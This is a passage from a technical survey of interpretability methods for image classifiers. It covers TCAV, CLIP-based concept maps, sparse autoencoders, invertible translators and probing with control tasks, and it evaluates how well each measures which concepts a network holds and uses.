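With five runs and the halved threshold of 0.025, t would have to exceed about 3.50, so this concept fails. With 500 runs and the same spread, an average of only 0.52 would pass, because the test checks that an effect is consistent and doesn't show that it is large. Only the random pictures change between runs, so the test also can't detect a badly chosen set of concept pictures.

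At the layers where Esser and colleagues cut their two classifiers, a single CAV can only give a TCAV score of 0 or 1. Only a linear layer follows, so the gradient is the same row of weights for every picture, and S(x) is therefore the same too. An average score of 0.8 over many runs would mean that 80 percent of the CAVs gave a score of 1, and would not show how pictures differ.

### What TCAV found in 2017

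Kim and colleagues applied the method to GoogLeNet and Inception V3. It linked red to fire engines, stripes to zebras and arms to dumbbells. The dumbbell result used only 30 pictures per concept, taken from a search engine. The method also linked the concept "female" to aprons, although gender was not among the networks' classes. Dots scored high for zebras in one layer of GoogLeNet, but the significance test removed them.

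They also tested TCAV on a case where the right answer was approximately known. They wrote captions onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different proportion of wrong captions. A network that relies on the picture should still do well when the captions are removed. For cabs, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image concept both stayed high. For cucumbers, both rose as the proportion of wrong captions increased.

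Fifty people then looked at heatmaps for two of these networks and judged whether the image or the caption mattered more. They were right 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. They had no TCAV scores to interpret, so the study is better evidence about those heatmaps than about how well people understand TCAV.

### Directions that depend on the example pictures

The main weakness of concept directions is that they depend on the pictures used to define them. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) analyses the variability caused by the random pictures. It proves that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV from logistic regression falls as 1/n, where n is the number of random pictures. Experiments with ResNet-50 and several other networks were consistent with this result. S(x) becomes more stable at the same rate.

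In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's settings, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as the random set's size n grew. The cause seems to be pictures whose true sensitivity is close to zero. A better CAV brings S(x) closer to zero for such a picture, but the sign of S(x) is still as likely to be positive as negative, and the score counts only signs. Averaging the score over s separate random sets reduces its variance as 1/s. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend many moderately sized sets for a stable score, and one large set with the difference of averages for a stable direction.

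Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, change the score instead. They replace the yes-or-no vote with a gradual one:

vote = G(α · S(x))

G is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The parameter α sets how steeply it rises. With α = 2, the four zebras score 0.71 with the first CAV and 0.60 with the second, compared with 0.75 and 0.50 under the old count.

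A normal model gives a simple argument for this. If the sensitivity of one picture varies normally across random sets, with mean m and standard deviation τ, the share of positive votes over many sets approaches G(m/τ), a smooth function of m. Averaging many hard votes therefore takes a lot of computation to produce a soft one. Schnoor and colleagues derive a value of α for which a single CAV, trained on all the pictures, has the same expected score as the average over many small sets and no larger variance. This advice is consistent with that of Wenkmann and Garreau, despite the apparent conflict, because it applies to a different score.

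Neither remedy helps with the choice of concept pictures, which Wenkmann and Garreau treat as fixed. They cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which different picture collections for the same concept gave CAVs with low cosine similarity. Using more random pictures makes the direction more stable, but it may still represent the wrong concept.

Nicolson and colleagues studied how this happens:

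- **Entanglement.** A CAV for "striped" may also separate red pictures from others. Its TCAV score then includes the effect of red.
- **Position.** If the stripes are always on the left, the CAV can come to mean "stripes on the left". Kim and colleagues flatten the whole grid into one vector, which makes this possible.
- **Layer.** Directions in two layers generally don't have the same effect on the output, so a TCAV score describes one layer.

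The layer problem arises because the same change in one layer can have different effects on the next. For example, if the next step sets negative numbers to zero, adding 1 to an entry raises the result by 1 when the entry is 5 but has no effect when it is −5. No single vector in the next layer can match both effects.

In a skin-cancer classifier, entanglement made the TCAV results uninterpretable, and the choice of negative pictures substantially changed what a CAV meant. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs in several layers, checking whether related concepts have similar vectors, and visualising how CAVs depend on position. They also use this dependence to test whether a classifier treats a concept the same way everywhere, by comparing CAVs for different positions. Kim and colleagues partly address the problem of related concepts by training the CAV against pictures of the alternatives,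 such as dots and meshes, instead of random pictures.

The best direction for detecting a concept can also be the wrong one for changing it. Suppose the concept adds 1 to the first of z's two entries, and both entries share the same random disturbance. The best linear classifier uses u = (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry cancels the disturbance. But the concept moves z along (1, 0), which is the difference of the averages. If the gradient of the class score is (1, 2), adding the concept raises the score by 1. The difference of averages correctly gives S = 1, but the classifier's direction gives S = 1 − 2 = −1, so TCAV would report that the concept lowers the score. Such extreme cases may be rare, since Wenkmann and Garreau found that different ways of computing CAVs gave very similar vectors in their experiments.

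### One linear map to CLIP's space

A CAV requires a new set of pictures for every concept. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, replace them with words. They fit one linear layer that predicts CLIP's vector for a picture from the classifier's vector for the same picture:

(W, b) = argmin  average over x of ‖ Wᵀz + b − clip(x) ‖²

The fit uses ImageNet's training images without their class labels, and six passes through the data are enough. The CLIP model is ViT-B/16, whose vectors have 512 entries, so the layer has about one million parameters for a ResNet-50.

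A concept then needs only a phrase, such as "red food". CLIP's text encoder embeds the phrase in several templates ("a photo of …"), and the average of the results is the concept vector q. The translator's output for this concept is the cosine similarity between q and the mapped picture Wᵀz + b. Before the division by lengths, this is

q · (Wᵀz + b) = (Wq) · z + q · b

so Wq is a concept direction in the classifier's own layer. It plays the same role as a CAV, without any example pictures for the concept.

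Moayeri and colleagues tested this by having classifiers trained only on ImageNet sort pictures into new categories by name. Transformers trained without labels reached 85 percent when sorting animals into 17 broad groups. Most models did better than CLIP itself at naming colours, but that test had only one plain patch for each of 11 colours, so a single mistake lowers a model's score by 9 percentage points.

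A larger test used RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet pictures in ten classes with labels for 28 attributes. The test measured how well the similarities separate pictures with an attribute from pictures without it, using the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A ResNet-50 averaged 0.8, with the best results for object parts and the worst for colours. A linear classifier trained on the 28 similarities alone reached 93.8 percent accuracy on the ten classes, compared with 94.5 percent for one trained on the true attribute labels. That is surprisingly close for such imperfect predictions. The similarities probably also carry class information unrelated to the named attributes, a problem Lee and colleagues call concept leakage.

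The training objective affects how general the translation is. Moayeri and colleagues also trained the linear layer to match each picture with the text vector of its class name. The resulting layer did about 5 percent better on tasks close to ImageNet but 11 percent worse on unrelated ones, and this objective requires labels.

### From a vector back to words

The same map can also be used to translate a vector in the classifier's layer into a word. Moayeri and colleagues mapped the vector to CLIP's space and passed the result to ZeroCap, an existing captioning method in which CLIP guides the language model GPT-2. They tried this on the weight vectors that three networks use to compute ImageNet class scores, with ZeroCap continuing the prompt "Image of a" with one word for each class.

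Human raters then saw a collage of pictures from the class and judged whether the word was relevant. They accepted 95.1 percent of the words for a ResNet-50, 94.5 percent for the transformer Swin and 92.2 percent for a self-supervised transformer. Relevance is a lenient standard, because "animal" is relevant to every breed of dog. The vectors are also easy cases because each belongs to a class with a name, and directions for things with no common name would be harder.

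### When the translation adds its own errors

A mistake in a text-based translation can come from the classifier, the linear map or CLIP. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) give an example of a CLIP mistake in *Interpreting and Controlling Vision Foundation Models via Text Explanations*. CLIP recognised 94 percent of a set of satellite pictures of forests, but after they wrote the word "ocean" on the pictures, it labelled 99 percent of them as ocean. They interpreted the internal vectors of CLIP's transformer in words, found the ones that stood for written text and set them to zero. CLIP then recognised 98 percent of the altered pictures as forest.

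This error does not necessarily carry over to Text-To-Concept. The method uses CLIP's image encoder only to supply training targets, and the map's input for a new picture comes from the classifier. The map can therefore reproduce CLIP's confusion only to the extent that the classifier's features predict it. Errors in CLIP's text encoder carry over in full, because the method uses its vectors directly. Moayeri and colleagues found that the text encoder often ignores negation and gives the words of a long phrase uneven weight. To work around this, they split "a dog on the beach at sunset" into three phrases and require a high similarity to each. To express "not", they require a low similarity.

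The linear map can add concepts that the classifier doesn't represent, because a least-squares fit predicts whatever usually occurs with the features. Suppose a classifier recognises fire engines but has discarded colour. Most fire engines in ImageNet are red, so the map sends their features to CLIP vectors close to the one for the word "red", and the translation wrongly indicates that the classifier represents colour. The decoder that produced blue skies from colourless edge features made the same error. The plain colour patches are useful here, though there are few of them, because they contain no object from which the map could infer the colour.

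The map can also miss concepts that are present. Most of the models barely exceeded chance on handwritten digits, and Moayeri and colleagues suggest that they may not represent what distinguishes digits. But in Alain and Bengio's experiment, a trained probe classified digits from random features with 2 percent error. More likely, the ResNets' features do separate digits, and a map fitted to ImageNet photographs does not preserve the difference. CLIP also struggled with these digits.

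### Descriptions inside CLIP's own ResNet

The linear map is unnecessary if the network's output already lies in CLIP's space. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, study the version of CLIP whose image encoder is a ResNet. Its last step is attention pooling, in which several heads each compute a weighted average over the grid and map the result to the output space. They write the output as a sum over neurons j and heads h:

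output = Σ_j Σ_h ( Σ_i a_{h,i} · z_{i,j} ) · w_{j,h}

Here z_{i,j} is the value of neuron j at position i, a_{h,i} is the weight head h gives to that position, and w_{j,h} is a fixed vector in the shared space of images and text. Each neuron-head pair contributes a single number times w_{j,h}, and researchers can compare w_{j,h} with the vectors of words.

Bu and Gandelsman report that one direction per pair preserves the full ImageNet accuracy of 70.7 percent, compared with 66.9 percent for one per neuron. The result for pairs follows from the formula, so their finding about sparsity is more informative. When they kept a fixed 20 percent of the pairs and replaced the rest with their averages, accuracy fell by only about 5 percent.

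The method describes a neuron-head pair by approximating its vector as a weighted sum of the vectors of up to 64 words, chosen from the 30,000 most common English words. The strongest words for neuron 624 alone are "wings", "butterfly" and "kite". For the same neuron paired with head 21, they are "butterfly" (+2.64), "roses" (−1.17) and "grizzlies" (+0.91), and the pictures with the pair's largest contributions mostly show butterflies on clothing. The descriptions can be misleading. Another pair responds to pictures of people, but its strongest words are "cnn", "cto" and "varsity". Many pairs still respond to more than one thing. The method is more precise than Text-To-Concept because it doesn't need a fitted map, but it doesn't apply to an ordinary classifier, whose output has no connection to text.

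### Sparse autoencoders

CAVs and text vectors find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from the activations themselves. For a convolutional layer, its input is usually the vector of channels at one position of the grid, which is what z stands for in this part. The encoder computes a list of non-negative numbers aᵢ(z), most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

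ẑ = b + Σᵢ aᵢ(z) dᵢ

The vectors dᵢ are the dictionary entries. The loss adds a penalty for activity to the reconstruction error:

ℓ = ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ(z) ‖dᵢ‖

Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could shrink the penalty by making all the aᵢ tiny and the dictionary entries dᵢ correspondingly long. The dictionary can have many more entries than the layer has channels, so an SAE, unlike an invertible translator, can represent concepts in superposition with separate entries.

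Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the first five layers of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many entries as the input had channels, and training covered five billion vectors. On each pass, Gorton sampled ten positions per picture in proportion to the size of their activations, because most positions show background and produce small activations.

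Earlier work had found a family of neurons in this network that each respond to curves at a particular orientation, but some orientations were missing. Gorton showed the SAE artificial curves of many orientations and radii and found entries that respond to several of the missing orientations. The SAE also split mixed neurons into separate entries. For example, it split a neuron that prefers boundaries with fur on one side into one entry for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur. Gorton considers these selected examples representative but does not try to show this systematically.

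GoogLeNet's later layers consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes. To save computation, Gorton first trained on one branch per layer, assuming that each concept would stay within a branch. But in an SAE trained on all branches of one layer, even the most specialised entry had only about 80 percent of its positive weight on the branch with 5 × 5 filters, so dictionaries for single branches miss some concepts. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) extended the work to later layers. A k-sparse autoencoder replaces the penalty by keeping only the k largest aᵢ and setting the others to zero. Bozoukov also used the same weights for the encoder and the decoder, and reports that the two changes together leave fewer entries that never respond.

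### How the penalty selects a dictionary

Gorton's most instructive example is neuron 359 in layer mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three entries, one for each orientation and one that responded to both. In two further SAEs with a larger λ, the entry for both orientations had a lower maximum activation, and the single-orientation entries had higher ones.

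A small calculation shows why this is to be expected. Suppose a left curve produces z = (1, 1, 0) and a right curve produces z = (1, 0, 1), so the first neuron is active for both. One dictionary has one entry for each neuron: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). It rebuilds the left curve with two active entries and a penalty of 2λ. Another dictionary has one entry for each curve, such as (1, 1, 0)/√2 for the left one. It rebuilds the left curve with one active entry and a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so the losses differ only in the penalty, which is lower for the more readable dictionary. When λ is small, this difference is small too, and training may end with either dictionary or a mixture of the two.

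A dictionary therefore depends partly on the training settings. It can also differ between runs with identical settings, because the loss, unlike that of a probe, is not convex, and different starting weights can lead to different entries. Gorton's comparison offers limited reassurance, since both single-curve entries had counterparts in all three dictionaries. But Gorton varied the penalty, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of a dictionary would stay the same if only the starting weights changed. A researcher who wants to rely on an entry can train several SAEs and check whether it recurs.

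### Naming the entries

Training gives each entry a number, and its meaning has to be found separately. Gorton collected pictures from ten equal intervals between zero and an entry's highest activation. The strongest examples alone can suggest a clean concept that doesn't hold at lower activations. Gorton also used feature visualisation, which starts from noise and optimises an image to make the entry respond strongly. The artificial curves were a stronger test because they varied one property at a time.

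The mapping to CLIP could supply candidate names for dictionary entries, since each entry is a vector in the classifier's layer. Errors in the map and in CLIP would carry over to the names. The names would also describe an entry by what usually accompanies it in photographs, so a curve detector could be named after wheels or plates.

### Matrix factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation is an older relative of the SAE. It stacks the activation vectors of many positions as the rows of a matrix Z and approximates it by a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

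Z ≈ AB,  A ≥ 0,  B ≥ 0

Each row of B is a concept direction, and the matching column of A gives the concept's strength at each position, which can be drawn as a map over the picture. The user chooses the number of concepts, usually far smaller than the number of channels. Because the entries of A and B cannot be negative, concepts can only add to one another, so they tend to correspond to parts of objects.

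Lee and colleagues group this method with principal component analysis and k-means clustering. K-means represents each vector by exactly one concept, the centre of its cluster. With few concepts, all three methods are easier to inspect than an SAE with thousands of entries, but they cannot represent rare concepts.

### The families compared

The parameter counts in the table are for a layer with 2,048 entries, like the last hidden vector of a ResNet-50. The SAE is assumed to have eight times as many dictionary entries as its input has channels.

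| Translator | Supervision | Information lost | Carrying edits back | Who names the factors | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible | Pairs that share or differ in a concept | None | Exact inverse | Whoever chooses the pairs | 302 million |
| Probe or CAV | Example pictures for each concept | All but one number per concept | Add a multiple of the direction | Whoever collects the examples | About 2,000 per concept |
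| Text-based (linear map to CLIP) | Unlabelled pictures and a trained CLIP | At least 1,536 of 2,048 dimensions | Add a multiple of Wq; no unique inverse | Whoever writes the phrase | 1 million |
| SAE | Unlabelled pictures | The reconstruction error | Add the change in aᵢ times dᵢ | A person, after training | 67 million |
| Matrix factorisation | Unlabelled pictures | Everything outside a few directions | Add the change in a coefficient times its direction | A person, after training | About 2,000 per concept |

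The amount of information lost matters less for editing than the table might suggest. To change one SAE entry, a researcher can leave the original z in place and add only the difference:

z* = z + (aᵢ* − aᵢ) dᵢ

The reconstruction error then stays in z*, and an edit of size zero returns z exactly, as it does with an invertible translator, a CAV or a text direction.

The more important difference is the path that an edit takes. Adding a multiple of a fixed vector moves z along a straight line, in the same direction for every picture. Such a line can leave the region where real vectors lie, as with the ghosting between autoencoder codes, whereas a well-trained invertible translator can bend the path to stay inside that region. TCAV mostly avoids the problem by taking an infinitely small step, but it therefore can't predict the effect of a large change.

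## Measuring which factors a classifier holds and which it uses

A classifier holds a factor if someone can recover it from a layer, and uses the factor if changing it in that layer changes the classifier's output. A classifier can hold a factor that has little effect on its output. For example, when a picture combines the outline of one object with the texture of another, ImageNet classifiers tend to label it by texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that linear probes on AlexNet's convolutional layers still identified the outline correctly in 77.9 percent of such pictures, compared with 65.6 percent for the texture.

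At the last hidden layer of the digit classifier, Ψ turns the 64 numbers in z into ten class scores by weighted sums, and the class probabilities depend only on the nine independent differences between those scores. So z can move in at least 55 independent directions without changing any probability. For a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, the same count gives at least 1,049 of 2,048 directions. A translator can read any information z holds along these directions, but the classifier's output can't depend on it.

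### The share of a factor that a layer explains

Rombach and colleagues measure what a layer holds by swapping the roles of z and v in their measure of invariance. They fix v, change the picture that supplies z, and record how much a single factor F varies:

share = E_v′[ Var_x T(t⁻¹(v′ | Φ(x)))_F ] / Var_{x,v} T(t⁻¹(v | Φ(x)))_F

If a factor equals 0.6 z + 0.8 v, as the code did in the one-number example, v accounts for 64 percent of its variance and z for the other 36 percent.

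The two shares add up to 100 percent only if z and v contribute separately. If the factor is the product z · v, for example, changing z alone produces all of the variance on average, and so does changing v alone, so both shares are 100 percent. Yet the best prediction of the factor from z is always zero, because v is negative as often as it is positive. A high share therefore shows that the factor responds to z, but not that z determines it.

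### SqueezeNet over 40,000 training steps

Rombach and colleagues applied the measure to SqueezeNet as it learned to classify ColorMNIST digits. They saved the network at 20 evenly spaced points between step 0 and step 40,000 and trained a separate conditional INN for each. The autoencoder and the translator, with factors for digit, digit colour and background colour, stayed the same. They computed each share from 10,000 samples.

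| Factor | Share explained by z at step 4,000 | At step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 2.57% | 36.08% |
| Background colour | 38.44% | 2.76% |

Most of the change happened between steps 10,000 and 15,000, and the digit share rose together with the network's accuracy. The network did not have to discard colour in this layer. It could have kept both properties and left the final classification layer to ignore one of them, as the 55 free directions of the other digit classifier would allow. Accuracy alone therefore could not show whether this layer had discarded colour.

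The 36 percent looks low for a layer whose samples nearly all show the right digit. This is partly because ten digits have only ten average factor vectors, which span at most nine dimensions. If the digit factor had 12 entries, each with variance one, the choice of digit could explain at most 9/12, or 75 percent, of its variance. The remaining gap suggests that much of this factor encodes how a digit is drawn, or that t itself adds variation. Either way, the trend over training is more informative than the distance from 100 percent.

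### What an untrained network already holds

At step 0, when SqueezeNet's weights were still random, its layer already represented background colour and, to a lesser degree, digit colour. Rombach and colleagues point out that pixels encode colour directly and that the background has more pixels than the digit. Finding colour in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to represent it during training.

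*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) found the same with linear probes. Its images each combine a shape, a texture and a colour, with seven values of each in training, so guessing is right 14.3 percent of the time. In an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 with random weights, the probes recovered colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer, and shape more accurately than texture. Training the networks to classify one property made that property easier to recover and the other two harder, though all three stayed above chance. A probe may likewise be able to recover colour from SqueezeNet despite its small colour share, since t has to model the whole code and can miss a faint signal.

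A network can also lose properties that would have helped it. When shape and colour both predicted the class perfectly, AlexNet kept colour, and shape became harder to recover in some layers than before training. Hermann and Lampinen also trained a small network on strings of 32 binary digits containing an easy clue and a difficult one. The difficult clue was right 90 percent of the time, but the network relied more on the easy one even when that was right only 80 percent of the time. Probes recovered the easy clue fairly well even when it didn't predict the class, but they recovered the difficult clue reliably only when the network used it. A successful probe is therefore better evidence that a network uses a property when that property is hard to compute.

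An untrained network is also a useful baseline for the translator. *Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up co-authored by Esser and Ommer, trained small convolutional read-outs on frozen ResNet-50 features. One kind marks the object's outline, and another also names the object at every pixel. Scores are the average percentage overlap with the correct regions.

| Task and read-out | Random weights | Trained on ImageNet | Trained together with the read-out |
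|---|---|---|---|
| Outline, 1 layer | 48.0 | 70.6 | 80.2 |
| Outline, 3 layers | 58.0 | 79.8 | 82.2 |
| Named regions, 1 layer | 6.1 | 50.9 | 62.7 |
| Named regions, 3 layers | 6.0 | 61.6 | 68.1 |

Adding two more layers to the read-out raises the outline score by 9.2 points on the network trained on ImageNet and by 10.0 on the random network, so this improvement evidently comes from the read-out itself. For named regions, the extra layers add 10.7 points on the trained network and nothing on the random one, so there they extract information that training created.

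Accounting for the baseline also makes the network seem to learn shape more slowly. Islam and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 reached 97 percent of its final outline score within ten passes through ImageNet (77.1 of 79.4). Subtracting the random network's 58.0 from both scores lowers the figure to 89 percent.

They also count dimensions with the softmax rule that Esser and colleagues use to set the size of their factors, which gives 349 dimensions for shape and 692 for texture out of 2,048. If the scores are divided by the number of entries, as in the earlier released code, even a concept that explained nothing would receive about 367 dimensions when paired with the same texture factor. The read-out scores are evidence that the layer holds shape information, but the count of 349 alone is not.

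### Moving one factor and recording the predictions

To test use, Esser and colleagues change one factor of a picture's hidden vector and follow the effect through the rest of the classifier. They call this network response analysis:

1. Compute z = Φ(x) and its factors T(z).
2. Move one factor by a small random step and keep the others fixed.
3. Convert the result back with T⁻¹ and apply Ψ.
4. Record the class scores and the predicted class, then continue from step 2.

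Unlike TCAV, this tests steps of a real size.

The random steps follow an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a constant pull towards zero. The paper prints the update as

z̃_{k,t+1} = −γ z̃_{k,t} + σ W_t

where W_t is standard normal noise, γ sets the pull and σ the size of the noise. The usual form is

z̃_{k,t+1} = (1 − γ) z̃_{k,t} + σ W_t

The printed right-hand side is the usual expression for the change in one step, so the old value z̃_{k,t} probably went missing.

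The difference matters for the choice of noise. Write either update as a · z̃ + σW. A variance of V becomes a²V + σ² after one step, so a variance of one stays at one if σ² = 1 − a². For the two forms this gives

- usual form, a = 1 − γ: σ² = 2γ − γ²
- printed form, a = −γ: σ² = 1 − γ²

With γ = 0.1, the usual form requires noise of variance 0.19. A factor entry that starts at 2.0 moves to about 1.8 on average after one step and 1.62 after two, so the influence of its starting value fades gradually. The printed form requires noise of variance 0.99 and moves the same entry to around −0.2 on average after a single step. The result is almost a fresh draw, which would defeat the stated purpose of staying close to the input.

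Noise of the wrong size can distort the result in either direction. With σ = 1 in the usual form, the variance grows to 1/0.19, or about 5.3, and T⁻¹ receives values that were rare in training. The classifier may then react to how unusual the vector is. With a variance of 0.19 in the printed form, the entries shrink to a standard deviation of about 0.44, so the walk covers only the middle of the factor's range and may miss a real effect. Esser and colleagues give no values for γ and σ.

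The length of the walk matters too. At γ = 0.1, one step has exactly the distribution that T's training assumes for two pictures sharing the concept, so a single step in the digit factor should usually leave the digit unchanged. The correlation with the starting point falls below a half after seven steps and to about a tenth after 22. Because each step pulls the factor towards zero rather than its starting point, by then the test amounts to replacing the factor with that of a random picture.

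### Colour, greyscale and roundness

For the ColorMNIST classifier, walks in the digit factor changed both the class scores and the predicted digit, while walks in the colour factor barely changed either. Esser and colleagues also drew the altered vectors on a UMAP plot, a two-dimensional map designed to keep neighbouring vectors close together. The digit walk moved between clusters of different digits, and the colour walk stayed mostly within one cluster. They conclude that the classifier is almost invariant to colour.

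The digit result shows that the edits can change the output when they should, so the lack of response to colour edits doesn't come from a broken procedure. The colour result is weaker than the digit result because the paper doesn't use labels to check that the colour factor follows colour. The conclusion about colour is still very plausible, since the random colours were useless for the task and SqueezeNet discarded colour under similar conditions.

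For the ResNet-50 trained on AnimalFaces, changing the greyscale factor did not affect the class scores, while changing the roundness factor often changed the predicted class. The paper numbers the two factors in opposite orders in two places, but both times it identifies greyscale as the factor with no effect. The effect of roundness may be partly due to texture, which also varies in the sketch-based pairs.

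Both experiments also fail to control for the size of the edit. The digit factor has twice as many entries as the colour factor, and the same random walk in both can move z by quite different distances. Moving z equally far in a random direction, or changing the same number of randomly chosen entries, would show how much of the response is specific to the factor. The results appear only as plots, with no number for how often the prediction changed.

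### FaceNet and edited faces

With FaceNet, Rombach and colleagues made the edits in pictures instead of in a hidden layer. They encoded a CelebA photograph, translated the code into factors for hair colour, glasses, gender, beard, age and smiling, and replaced one factor with that of a random face that differed in the attribute. After translating back and decoding, they had an edited picture x*. They then averaged the distance

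‖f(x) − f(x*)‖

between the two FaceNet embeddings over the test set. Edits to gender and glasses moved the embedding most.

This avoids one weakness of response analysis, because FaceNet receives an image and computes every layer itself. But it tests the whole network, so it can't show in which layer a factor matters. The distances also include decoder error, because x is a photograph and x* is a reconstruction. Comparing x* with an unedited reconstruction would remove most of that error. The error affects all six factors, so it distorts their ranking less than it distorts the distances.

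The ranking also has a problem, because some edits change more of the picture than others. Rombach and colleagues note that changing gender also changed hair length, and that changing the beard factor had no effect on women's faces. The average for beards therefore includes many pictures that hardly changed, so FaceNet may be more sensitive to beards than it appears.

They take the response to glasses as a sign that FaceNet fails to identify people who put glasses on. The distance alone doesn't show this, because FaceNet would fail only if the edited face were farther from the original than the limit for accepting two pictures as the same person. Reporting the distance between ordinary pairs of photographs of one person would have shown how serious the effect is.

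### When the translator does the work

Research on language models has raised a more general objection to treating a probe's success as evidence that a layer holds a factor. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, argue that if a representation loses no information, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Even raw pixels hold a picture's class in this sense, because a classifier can compute the class from them. A successful probe may therefore have found the factor in the layer, or it may have learned to compute the factor itself.

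Their remedy is a control task, which has the same form as the real one but random answers. The real task was to name the part of speech of each word from the vectors of ELMo, a language model. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary receives a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

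selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate, but the one with 1,000 units memorises random tags almost as well as it labels parts of speech, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is a popular way to restrain such probes, but it did not reliably help.

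Hewitt and Liang also show why an untrained network isn't a sufficient baseline. A linear probe reached 96.3 percent accuracy on a version of the network with an untrained final part and 96.6 percent on ELMo's second layer. Accuracy alone would suggest that training added almost nothing, but selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained version and 31.4 on the trained layer. The probe on the untrained version probably relied more on recognising individual words, which the trained layer makes harder.

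Control tasks also have a weakness, because making the answers random doesn't guarantee that only the probe can supply them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48 percent on the control task. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. Low selectivity doesn't establish what the probe relied on, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* also notes.

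The criticism is fairly strong against invertible translators because they are large. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) recommends restricting such a map to a fixed set of simple functions, to avoid trivial results, and checking it with interventions. An exact inverse makes interventions easy but doesn't fully solve the problem.

Suppose that z has two entries, a and b, each +1 or −1, and that the classifier's output depends only on a. Let the concept be whether the two entries agree, which is given by the product ab. If an invertible translator outputs (ab, b), changing the first factor while keeping the second fixed flips a, so the classifier's output changes. If it instead outputs (ab, a), the same change flips b, and the classifier's output stays the same. Both translators preserve all the information in z and have a factor that matches the concept perfectly, yet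 under response analysis the concept appears used with the first translator and unused with the second. The result depends on what the other factors hold fixed, and in a trained translator those factors include a residual factor whose meaning nobody has specified.

The 2020 studies ran few of these checks. Rombach and colleagues included the untrained SqueezeNet, but Esser and colleagues report no untrained baseline, and neither paper reports a control task. A control task for CelebA could give every celebrity a random yes-or-no label, train a factor on pairs that share the label, and test it on new photographs of the same people. If this factor agreed as well within pairs as the glasses factor, the translator would be memorising faces.

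### Taking a concept out

A third check removes the concept and measures what the network can still do. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the method, Elazar and colleagues used a linear probe to find the directions that carry a property in a language model, removed them, and measured the change in performance. For a single direction u of length one, the removal is

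z* = z − (u · z) u

For z = (2.0, 1.0) and u = (0.8, 0.6), u · z is 2.2, and subtracting 2.2u from z gives z* = (0.24, −0.32), which has no component along u. If performance drops, this suggests that the network used something along that direction, though it may not be the named property, since concept directions can be entangled. If performance doesn't drop, the network may not have used the property, or it may have another copy elsewhere in z.

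With an invertible translator, one could remove a concept by replacing its factor with random draws from a standard normal, the distribution to which an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck walk converges. The 2020 papers don't report the resulting loss of accuracy, although the tools to measure it were available.

In a related 2021 experiment, Islam and colleagues ranked the neurons of two ResNet-50s by how strongly each one encodes shape or texture, kept only the top few percent, and trained a new read-out on them. Texture neurons gave the better result for the network trained on ordinary ImageNet, and shape neurons did for the one trained on stylised pictures. The experiment compared how useful the neurons are for marking objects, without involving the classifier's own final layer, so it is evidence about what the networks hold rather than what they use.

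*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a version with a better comparison, apparently on language models. It splits activations into sparse autoencoder entries and ranks them by how much a probe relies on them and by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Removing entries that ranked high on both lists changed the output far more often than removing the same number that mattered only to the probe, or the same number chosen at random. Many of the probe's entries therefore indicated a behaviour without causing it. Response analysis in 2020 lacked this comparison between sets of equal size.

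### A transformer that counts

Huang and Chang (2025) ran the clearest recent test on images in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count one to ten black squares and rectangles on a grid until it made no errors. Such a network keeps a separate vector for each patch of the picture and one extra vector, CLS, from which it computes the answer. For each layer, they trained linear probes to predict the count from a single vector. They also used activation patching, which copies vectors from one picture's computation into that of another picture with a different count, and checked whether the answer changed.

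| Vector | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does copying it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with an object | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Patch with an object | Final | Over 90% | No |
| CLS | Middle | Over 90% | No |
| CLS | Final | Over 90% | Yes |

In one test, both pictures contained the same square, and one also contained a rectangle. Copying only the square's vector in the middle layers, from the picture with two objects to the picture with one, changed the answer from 1 to 2. The square was identical in both pictures, so its vector must have carried information about the rest of the picture. With three or four objects, copying moved the answer towards the source picture's count, but often not all the way. Huang and Chang confirmed the general pattern on 20 pairs of pictures.

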